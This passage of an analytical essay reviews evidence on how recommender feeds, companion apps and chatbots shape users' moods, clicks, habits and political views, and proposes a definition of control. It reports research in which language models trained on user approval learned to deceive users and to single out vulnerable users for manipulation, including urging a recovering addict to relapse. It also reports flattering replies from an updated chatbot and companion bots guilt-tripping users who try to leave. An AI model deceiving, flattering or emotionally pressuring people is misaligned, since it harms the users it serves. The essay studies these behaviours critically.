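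A short-sighted system would not give up two minutes of viewing to create a habit, but it can still exploit one that already exists. Suppose the service shows item B once, by chance or to test a new video, and the user forms the habit. At the next session, the system predicts 14 minutes for B and 10 for A, so it recommends B from then on.

The company's own testing can also reintroduce the longer time horizon. If managers try several sets of weights for a few weeks each and keep the set with the best return rate, they favour whatever made people return, including any changes in the people themselves. This closely resembles the outer process in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, with managers doing the selecting, though the comparison is only an inference.

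Some companies have also used reinforcement learning directly. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes one such system, which Google ran on YouTube. Platforms therefore do run the type of software studied in the simulations, although the simulated versions are much simpler.

Platforms also use information other than clicks and viewing time. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers who were not asked. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

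X has also begun to label posts designed to provoke reactions. Mick reports that, according to X, the software leaves predicted replies out of the score of a post labelled as reply bait. But the public code lacks one of the switches involved, and Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force. If it is, X has in effect decided that some replies are poor evidence of what its users want.

A study of real X users suggests this worry is sensible. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the person chose, and in their "For You" feed. The "For You" algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts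 that matched them. According to the researchers, this happens because people often engage with things they disagree with, and the platform treats an angry reply as a sign of interest.

This is evidence of a mismatch between feeds and values, not of an induced preference shift. The comparison does not follow people over time, so it cannot show whether their values changed. If anything, the result counts against the idea that the feed has already changed its users' values to match what it shows, since the mismatch would then presumably be smaller. The feed could still change what people click on without changing their values. Field experiments that alter people's feeds can test for such changes more directly.

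### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot composes its own replies, while a recommender can only choose from posts that other people have written, so a chatbot has far more ways to please or influence the person reading. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Traditionally, these ratings came from paid raters who followed instructions. Companies can also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost less to collect and show what customers like.

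*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to win approval from simulated users, in settings that resembled everyday uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by manipulating or deceiving the user. In a ticket-booking task, for example, a model could earn approval by telling users that a failed booking had gone through.

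The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. In the best-known example, a user was recovering from drug addiction, and a model encouraged them to take the drug again.

This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. The average rating also hides the problem, because vulnerable users approve of what the model tells them. Williams and Carroll tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, occasionally making the manipulation harder to spot.

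The users were again artificial, and the researchers had designed some to reward harmful answers. A commercial developer would also normally combine user ratings with other signals. But a milder version of the same problem appeared in a real product within months.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation, said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In A/B tests, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI said it would now test for sycophancy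 before each release and treat behavioural problems as a reason to stop one.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It still shows that even sincere approval from users can mislead a developer. People liked the flattering answers individually but objected once they noticed the pattern.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial interest in long chats. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a GPT model play the user. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative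 ones by hand into six types.

When a user said goodbye, some companion chatbots complained that she was leaving too soon or hinted that she would miss something interesting. Others suggested that her departure would hurt them, pressed her with questions, or ignored the goodbye. A few role-played physically holding her back. Five of the six apps used such tactics, in response to about 37 per cent of users' farewells on average. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

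The researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion and then received either a manipulative or a neutral farewell. The manipulative farewells produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. That multiple is less dramatic than it sounds, because people who receive an ordinary goodbye hardly write anything afterwards. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Some wrote back to object, and a company that counted messages would record those replies as success.

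An audit of replies cannot establish how the apps came to produce them. A developer might have trained a model on session length or written instructions for a clingy character, or the model might have imitated the many stories in which lovers beg each other to stay. Only the first case would involve learning the tactic from engagement, as Williams and Carroll describe, but a company that tracks session length has little reason to remove it in any of the three.

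Some developers have since changed their products. In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. That November, Character.AI, one of the companies in the study, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This restriction protects children from the tactics but doesn't change how the characters respond when adults say goodbye.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to go further. In the last of the experiments, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. A developer who measured only the minutes after a goodbye would keep those farewells, but one who measured how many customers remained after six months might well drop them. Measuring over a longer period could therefore benefit the user here, although it favoured the habit in the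 video example.

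## How strong are the effects?

Simulated users change in whatever way the researchers allow, so measuring the strength of techno-social engineering requires experiments on real people. These experiments have measured four outcomes: how long people stay and what they click, how they feel, what they believe, and what they still want or do months later. Critics and companies often treat these outcomes as the same, but a design that easily changes what people click may have very little effect on what they believe.

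### Mood

The best-known experiment is the Facebook study that Frischmann discussed at the end of his 2014 paper. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how, for a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

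When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of similar size. Users who posted that week wrote an average of about 200 words, so a drop of 0.1 points means about one fewer positive word for every five people.

Psychologists often express such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The largest effects here had a *d* of 0.02, which would move someone from the exact middle of the range past fewer than one person in a hundred. The paper reports its smallest effect as *d* = 0.001, but this may be a misprint for 0.01. With two equal groups, *d* is roughly twice the *t* statistic (used to test whether a difference is due to chance) divided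 by the square root of the number of people. This formula reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes but gives 0.01 for this one, which had a *t* of 2.71 and about 310,000 people.

Either figure is negligible for one person. Kramer and his co-authors argue that it still matters for a population, since even *d* = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. That total mainly reflects Facebook's size. A better argument is that a small average change can move people near a threshold across it. Suppose mood follows a bell curve and the lowest 5 per cent of people need help. If everyone's mood fell by 0.001 standard deviations, the share needing help would rise to about 5.01 per cent, adding roughly 100,000 people among a billion users. A fall of 0.01 would add about a million.

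This calculation assumes that the words people post reveal how they feel. Users may just have matched their friends' tone, though Kramer and his co-authors doubt that mimicry explains everything, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words. The Society Pages, a sociology website, called the effects "really really tiny" and objected that the paper did not acknowledge how easily a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in such a large sample. A company might care more that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words overall.

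Facebook did not ask these users for permission. The researchers treated acceptance of its Data Use Policy as informed consent. People give the same kind of acceptance when they click "I agree". The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the practice may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

A more recent experiment asked people directly how they felt, often while they were still scrolling. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) covers 1,256 American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans and completed the study. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight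 features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After a three-day baseline, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Each treatment had its own control group.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness than their control group, and people who saw more reported increases of about the same size. Neither treatment changed how calm or excited people felt. A survey after the experiment, which asked about the previous week, found no significant differences in emotion. The feed affected people's feelings as they read, by far more than Facebook's experiment suggested, but the effect seems to have passed quickly.

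### Clicks and performative power

Platforms can change what people click much more easily. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose to measure a platform's power by how far it could change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. In slightly simplified notation, their definition is:

*P* = maximum over *f* of (1/*N*) × sum over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

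Here *N* is the number of users, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z*(*u*, *f*) is what that user would do if the platform made change *f*. The function "dist" measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over chance. The formula gives the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause with any one of the options open to it.

Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day, and under a new ranking they would watch 15, 20 and 15 minutes. Their viewing would change by 5, 0 and 15 minutes, an average of about 6.7 minutes. Total viewing would fall by only 10 minutes, or 3.3 per person, because one person's increase partly cancels another's decrease. Performative power counts both changes in full, since the platform caused both. If no other available ranking would change their viewing more on average, *P* is about 6.7 minutes.

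Testing a single change gives a lower bound on *P*, because some untested change might have a larger effect. The investigator does not need to know what the company wants, how its software works or what market it competes in. But she has to choose which behaviour to measure, and the result may depend on that choice, since a platform may have great power over viewing time and hardly any over votes.

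Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning what people want from steering what they do. A company with little performative power can do no better than predict what people already want, while a company with a lot of it can also profit by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell. In their theoretical model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, and competition between two companies offering perfect substitutes can reduce that power to zero. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, since a person who leaves one may lose touch with the people they know there.

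*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power in online search. Eighty-five people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their Google and Bing results. It worked in about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice, and recorded nearly 57,000 clicks over five months. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks when it stayed in place and 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. If the outcome is whether a user clicks that result, the performative power is therefore at least 0.27.

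Moving a result down the page and adding advertisements or shopping boxes had a larger effect together than either change had alone. In searches that normally showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding the advertisements and boxes reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent. This estimate is less certain because such searches made up only about 3 per cent of the data.

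Whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average, but relevance still mattered, because Google's original first choice did better in that position than the others did. The researchers had also approached the participants personally, so the sample may not represent the public. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in Britain when a result moved down two places, in its competition case against Google. These effects are much larger than any on mood, but clicking the first link takes little effort, and users may not care which of several adequate pages they read.

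### Feeds and political beliefs

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with Meta on several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and moved some of them to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These people spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. Yet after three months their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

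*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that people become extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. In this study of about 23,000 people, the researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in some users' feeds for three months and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with Guess.

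These results count against the claim that the feeds were driving people apart at the time. But the participants had already used Facebook or Instagram for years. If an algorithm had changed their opinions earlier, or had led them to follow accounts that still filled their feeds, turning it off for three months might not have undone those effects.

An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 could test that possibility, because about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026) reports the results for the 4,965 people who completed the study.

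Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on X's chronological feed, 82 per cent of those assigned to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The views of those assigned to the algorithm on policy and current events also moved in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, which would move someone in the middle of the range past about five people in a hundred. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

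Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. The sample for that comparison was three times as large, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the difference. Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one, more posts by political activists on both sides, and 58 per cent fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep the accounts they follow when they turn the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched would therefore have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never had.

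This plausibly explains why the Meta experiments found nothing, but there are other possible explanations. In the X study, researchers randomly assigned the feed people used during the experiment, but not the feed they had used before it. People who had already chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in personality, and may react differently to the same posts. The changes also seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. The study tested X's 2023 algorithm, which the company has since replaced with the system based on Grok.

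Seven weeks on either feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions about current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm did not promote the kind of content that would change people's feelings about the other party.

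Piccardi and colleagues give some reason to think so, since their experiment changed how people felt about the opposing party. Participants rated their warmth towards that party from 0 to 100 degrees. After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties, but that comparison sounds dramatic mainly because the national average moves slowly. Two degrees on a 100-degree scale is small, and the confidence interval for the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts runs from almost zero to about four degrees.

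Even so, the extension had this effect in a week, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. Removing most of the hostile posts also didn't significantly reduce how long people spent on the site or how often they liked and shared posts. X could apparently reduce hostility without losing much engagement, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

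The two X experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate what a platform's current algorithm does from what the platform could do. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X already offered, while Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking that X did not offer, which targeted one kind of content. Performative power depends on the most effective change a platform could make, so a null result for today's feed does not show that its owner lacks power over users' attitudes.

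### Persuasion by chatbots

Conversation changes opinions far more than a feed does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025, also published in *Science*) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved people 9.4 points further than the control group, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them nearly 12.

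A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Asking a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

Overall, 81 per cent of those claims were more accurate than not, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. False claims did not seem to add to the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. Accuracy apparently fell because the models ran short of good evidence as they tried to supply more of it.

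Personal information made the models more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's age, politics and reasons for her opinion, and trained others on such data. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. Training a model to choose the replies most likely to persuade helped more. It raised a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

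*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second study after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

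| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of that partner's claims were wrong.

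The AI was also better at raising money. Participants who had talked to either the AI or a canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. A study bonus is easier to give away than one's own money, but the gap is still striking because the canvassers were professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that raised funds for the same charity.

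People in these experiments agreed to talk, were paid and typically stayed for several minutes. Few voters would choose to argue about policy with a machine for that long, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The experiments show what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to persuade, but they did not measure how often ordinary conversations have a similar effect.

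### What lasts

Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 of the participants rated the issues again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Talking to the AI or a canvasser also made no detectable difference to a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

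A remaining change of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 15 minutes is small but not trivial. It could matter in a close vote if many people had such a conversation just before it. Repeated conversations might have a more durable effect, but nobody has yet shown this.

Effects on habits may last longer than effects on opinions. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them to cut their use of social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those participants used the apps for nearly an hour less each day while the payments lasted, and about 20 minutes less each day in the three weeks after the payments stopped. Their use did not return to its old level at once, which suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow, as in the invented example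 of the video service.

Other participants received a tool that let them set daily limits on their future use. They were not paid to use it, but they cut their time on the apps by about 16 per cent with it. People already content with their phone use would have had no reason to do that. The economists combined both results in a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. People would presumably endorse the rest of their use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what people really want, but the changes in screen time do not.

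This is the closest real-world evidence to the induced preference shifts in simulated recommenders. It shows that apps can be habit-forming, but not that a recommender learned to cultivate the habit or changed what people value. Similarly, the accounts that X users went on following keep influencing what they read even without further recommendations, but this doesn't show whether their tastes have changed. To find out, researchers would have to vary people's recommendations for a year or more and then see what they choose without the recommender. Platforms could run such a trial much more easily than outsiders.

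### Do critics exaggerate?

Some writers think critics of technology companies have believed the companies' own advertising. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow argues that firms such as Facebook and Google have good reason to tell advertisers they can change people's minds, and that critics repeat this sales pitch as a warning. He thinks the firms' power comes mostly from monopoly. A company that dominates search can decide what people find without any special insight into their psychology. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology but treats them as alarming instead of exciting.

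Research on nudges gives reason for caution about published effect sizes. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 published estimates and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, which would make nudges quite powerful. But journals prefer striking results, and researchers often don't publish disappointing ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may well work even if the average one does not.

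Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of all 126 trials run by two American organisations that test nudges for governments. The trials had 23 million participants. On average, the nudges increased the behaviour they aimed at, such as signing up for a programme, by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

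Much the same could be true of research on feeds and chatbots, since a finding that an algorithm changed nobody's mind is less newsworthy. Several of the experiments described here are somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, because they had large samples and the researchers registered their plans in advance. *Science* and *Nature* also published the null results from Facebook.

The evidence favours the sceptics on the claim that companies can use personal data to reprogramme people's beliefs. Personal data added less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness, and seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm did not change users' party loyalties. The findings on search also fit Doctorow's account, because Google could halve a website's traffic by moving its link down two places, even if it knew nothing about the person searching.

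But even on his account, a dominant company that can redirect clicks on this scale has power over what people do, whether or not it can change what they think. Monopoly also doesn't explain the habits that Allcott and his co-authors measured, or why a chatbot out-argues champion debaters. Someone may stay loyal to her party and still spend an hour a day on an app that she would rather use for 40 minutes.

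The modest average effect of nudges is also a poor guide to what a platform can achieve. A government office may test one new version of a letter and send it out if it helps a little, whereas a large platform can test hundreds of designs and keep the few that work best. The effects of those few will usually be somewhat smaller afterwards than they were in the test. Companies can also use designs that would not count as nudges. The aggressive dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment raised acceptance of a data protection plan by about 30 percentage points, roughly 20 times the average effect in the government trials.

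## Is this control, or only influence?

A useful definition of control has to cover both what the owner of an environment is trying to do and whether it works. A large effect on people's behaviour is not enough. A heatwave changes what people buy more than most advertisements do, but we wouldn't say the weather controls shoppers, because it has no aim. An aim is not enough either, since an advertiser can spend heavily and sell nothing.

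### A definition that evidence can test

Frischmann and Selinger write that Taylor's managers could "leverage control over the environment to control those within the environment". That describes the managers' method, but not when arranging someone's surroundings becomes control. Engineers use the word more precisely. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off to bring it to a set level. An open fire also warms the room but doesn't control its temperature, because it burns the same way however hot the room gets.

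The same pattern can exist between people. One party controls another's behaviour when it has a target for that behaviour, observes what the other does, and adjusts the other's environment to bring the behaviour closer to the target. If the adjustments fail, the party is only attempting control. An investigator can look for the target in a company's plans or in the weights of a ranking formula, for the observations in its logs, and for the adjustments in its records of experiments. The company's software can make the adjustments, as a thermostat does for a householder.

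The historian James Beniger, in *The Control Revolution* (1986), defined control more broadly, as purposive influence towards a predetermined goal, which would include a roadside billboard. Under the narrower definition, a billboard controls nobody unless the advertiser tracks how people respond and changes it accordingly. Digital environments make both steps easy. Frischmann and Selinger list the main parts of a "smart" environment as networked sensors, data, software that draws conclusions from the data, and actuators, which are devices that act on the surroundings. The only other requirement for control is a target, which whoever runs the environment can set.

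Control in this sense may be partial. Traffic control works even though any driver can run a red light. Control may also be harmless and welcome. A physiotherapist who watches a patient walk and keeps adjusting the exercises until the limp goes is controlling how the patient walks, which is what the patient wants.

Several related words describe other ways of affecting people. The table applies each of them to a student whose university wants her to exercise.

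| Relation | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Any effect on what she thinks or does, intended or not | Her roommate runs every morning, and she takes it up too |
| Persuasion | Reasons she can weigh for herself | A doctor explains what exercise does for the heart |
| Manipulation | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how she decides | An app invents friends who have exercised more than she has |
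| Coercion | A threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative | The university will not let her graduate unless she exercises |
| Domination | Power to interfere with her at will, whether or not anyone uses it | The university could double the requirement tomorrow without consulting anyone |
| Control | A target, observation and adjustment | An app sets a weekly goal, tracks her heart rate and changes its reminders until she reaches it |

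These relations overlap, since a controller may use threats or tricks as its adjustments. Unlike control, domination can exist without anyone acting. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed this idea in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Performative power, which measures how far a platform could change its users' behaviour, is closer to domination than to control, since the platform might never use it.

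Persuasion is harder to separate from control. A good salesperson also watches the customer's face and changes the pitch, but the customer can still judge the reasons on their merits. When developers train a chatbot to choose whichever reply persuades people most, each listener can still reject its arguments. But the developers have a target for the listeners' opinions, measure those opinions and adjust the chatbot until the opinions shift. Persuading each person can therefore be part of an attempt to control the opinions of the group.

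### Why not call it manipulation?

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. It argues that digital platforms are well suited to manipulation because the data they collect can reveal when a person is vulnerable. One example is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook denied offering advertisers a way to target people by their emotions. If an advertiser did use such a moment to sell a teenager something, she might buy it without realising why she had been so easy to convince. The paper argues that this wrongs her because she loses authorship of her decision. She acts on reasons that someone else has planted or exploited, and she cannot take account of an influence she doesn't know about.

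Their account explains what is wrong with hidden steering, which the definition of control does not. But it does not cover conditioning that is done openly, which is one reason Frischmann does not base his case on manipulation. A language-learning app may explain exactly how its streak works and let the user turn it off. If she still rushes through a lesson before midnight to keep her streak, the app has trained her to respond to a cue without hiding anything.

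The reaction to Facebook's experiment on emotions illustrates his other reason, that talk of manipulation turns attention to consent. Most critics debated whether the researchers should have obtained informed consent and whether Cornell University's ethics board should have done more. Frischmann asks readers to suppose that Facebook perfected the technique and let users choose the settings, so that they could "dial up some happiness". That would answer the complaint about consent but would not settle whether one company should be able to set the mood of hundreds of millions of people.

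Frischmann and Selinger describe a similar turn in a local dispute. A school district gave some pupils activity watches and asked them to keep the watches on for days at a time, even in bed and in the shower. One of the two authors, whose child was among those chosen, wrote to the superintendent and called the scheme a "child surveillance program". The phrase alarmed people who had not objected before. But very little changed, because better disclosure and informed consent seemed to meet the concern, and nobody had to decide whether schools should get young children used to constant monitoring.

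This is a good argument for looking beyond manipulation, but not for abandoning the concept. Someone who can see a cue has a chance to resist it, and hiding the cue removes that chance. The claim that open conditioning makes people "programmable" also needs separate evidence, since a user who follows one app's cues may ignore everyone else's. A definition based on targets, observation and adjustment lets an investigator ask whether a company is steering people before deciding whether it has deceived them.

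### The argument in steps

With the definition in place, the case against treating digital design as a neutral service can be set out as follows.

1. The company that runs a digital service has a target for its users' behaviour, such as longer viewing or more purchases. (Empirical)
2. The company observes what its users do. (Empirical)
3. The company, or its software, adjusts what users see and keeps the changes that bring their behaviour closer to the target. (Empirical)
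4. These adjustments succeed to some degree. (Empirical)
5. A party that does all this controls the behaviour in question to that degree. (Depends on the definition of control)
6. The company therefore controls some of its users' behaviour to some degree. (Follows from 1 to 5)
7. Users have limited means of noticing the adjustments or of leaving. (Empirical)
8. A service that steers people towards its owner's target, in ways they cannot easily notice or escape, is not neutral. (Depends on the definition of "neutral")
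9. The design is therefore a form of control and not a neutral service. (Follows from 6 to 8)

For a large social media feed, the first two premises are easy to establish. X's published weights show which reactions the company wants more of, and the feed could not work without a record of what each user has done. The third premise is well supported in general, because companies run A/B tests and retrain their models on new data, but it can be hard to prove for a particular button or menu because companies usually keep the test results private.

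The fourth premise limits the conclusion. Experiments have found large effects on clicks, moderate effects on habits and small or short-lived effects on most political attitudes. A platform may therefore control which links people open without controlling how they vote. Saying that a company "controls its users" without naming the behaviour claims more than the argument can support.

Evidence for the seventh premise is mixed. In the experiment that moved hostile posts up or down people's X feeds, most participants noticed no change. It is harder to generalise about how easily people can leave, since a weather app is far easier to abandon than a social network that all of one's relatives use.

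Critics are most likely to attack the definition in the fifth premise as too weak. A baker who sees that cinnamon buns sell best and moves them to the window has a target, watches the till and rearranges the shop, so by this definition the baker exercises some control over passers-by. That sounds odd mainly because the control is so slight. The baker has one window for everybody, changes it perhaps once a week, and puts the buns where everyone can see them and walk on. Calling it control would sound less odd if the baker could rearrange the window for each passer-by, using a record of everything that person had ever stopped to look at.

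The critics have a point about usage, because in everyday speech "control" often suggests that the person controlled could not have done otherwise, as with a puppet. The argument does not show that users are controlled in this sense. Anyone who establishes control in the engineer's sense and then condemns it as though users were puppets is using the word in two different senses.

It also matters whose target the system serves. The person in the room sets a thermostat's target, so we say that she controls the temperature, not that the manufacturer controls her. A search engine that finds what a user asked for works much the same way. The company starts to control the user when it adjusts the results towards its own target, such as clicks on advertisements. A single page of results can serve both targets, which is why people can honestly describe the same product as a helpful tool and as a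 means of steering them.

### From bridges to feedback

Other writers had argued for decades that technology is a form of power. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner examines the idea that we can judge machines by how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as by their efficiency and side effects. In his most famous example, Robert Moses, the official who built New York's parkways, supposedly kept the bridges over them low so that buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, could not reach the beaches. Later writers have questioned the story, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway. Even if the story is wrong, a bridge can keep excluding people long after its builder has died, without anyone there to turn them back.

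Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, applied this idea to the internet in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He described four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, which online means code. America Online, then a leading internet service, allowed no more than 23 people in a chat room, so its customers could not gather there in large numbers to protest against the company. People could have broken a law against large meetings, and enforcing it would have required police and courts, whereas the software applied the limit automatically. Lessig treats designers as rule-makers, like legislators, and shows that governments can regulate people indirectly by regulating code.

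A low bridge and a cap of 23 people are fixed constraints, so they are control as defined here only if somebody watches how people respond and makes changes. Karen Yeung's *"Hypernudge"* (2017) describes systems that have this feedback. They use data to update the choices a person sees as her behaviour changes, and they also revise those choices in light of trends across the whole population. The data go back to the designer too, who can reuse them for other purposes. Scholars commonly divide regulation into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. Yeung describes software that does all three continuously and for one person at a time, which comes closest to the definition of control used here.

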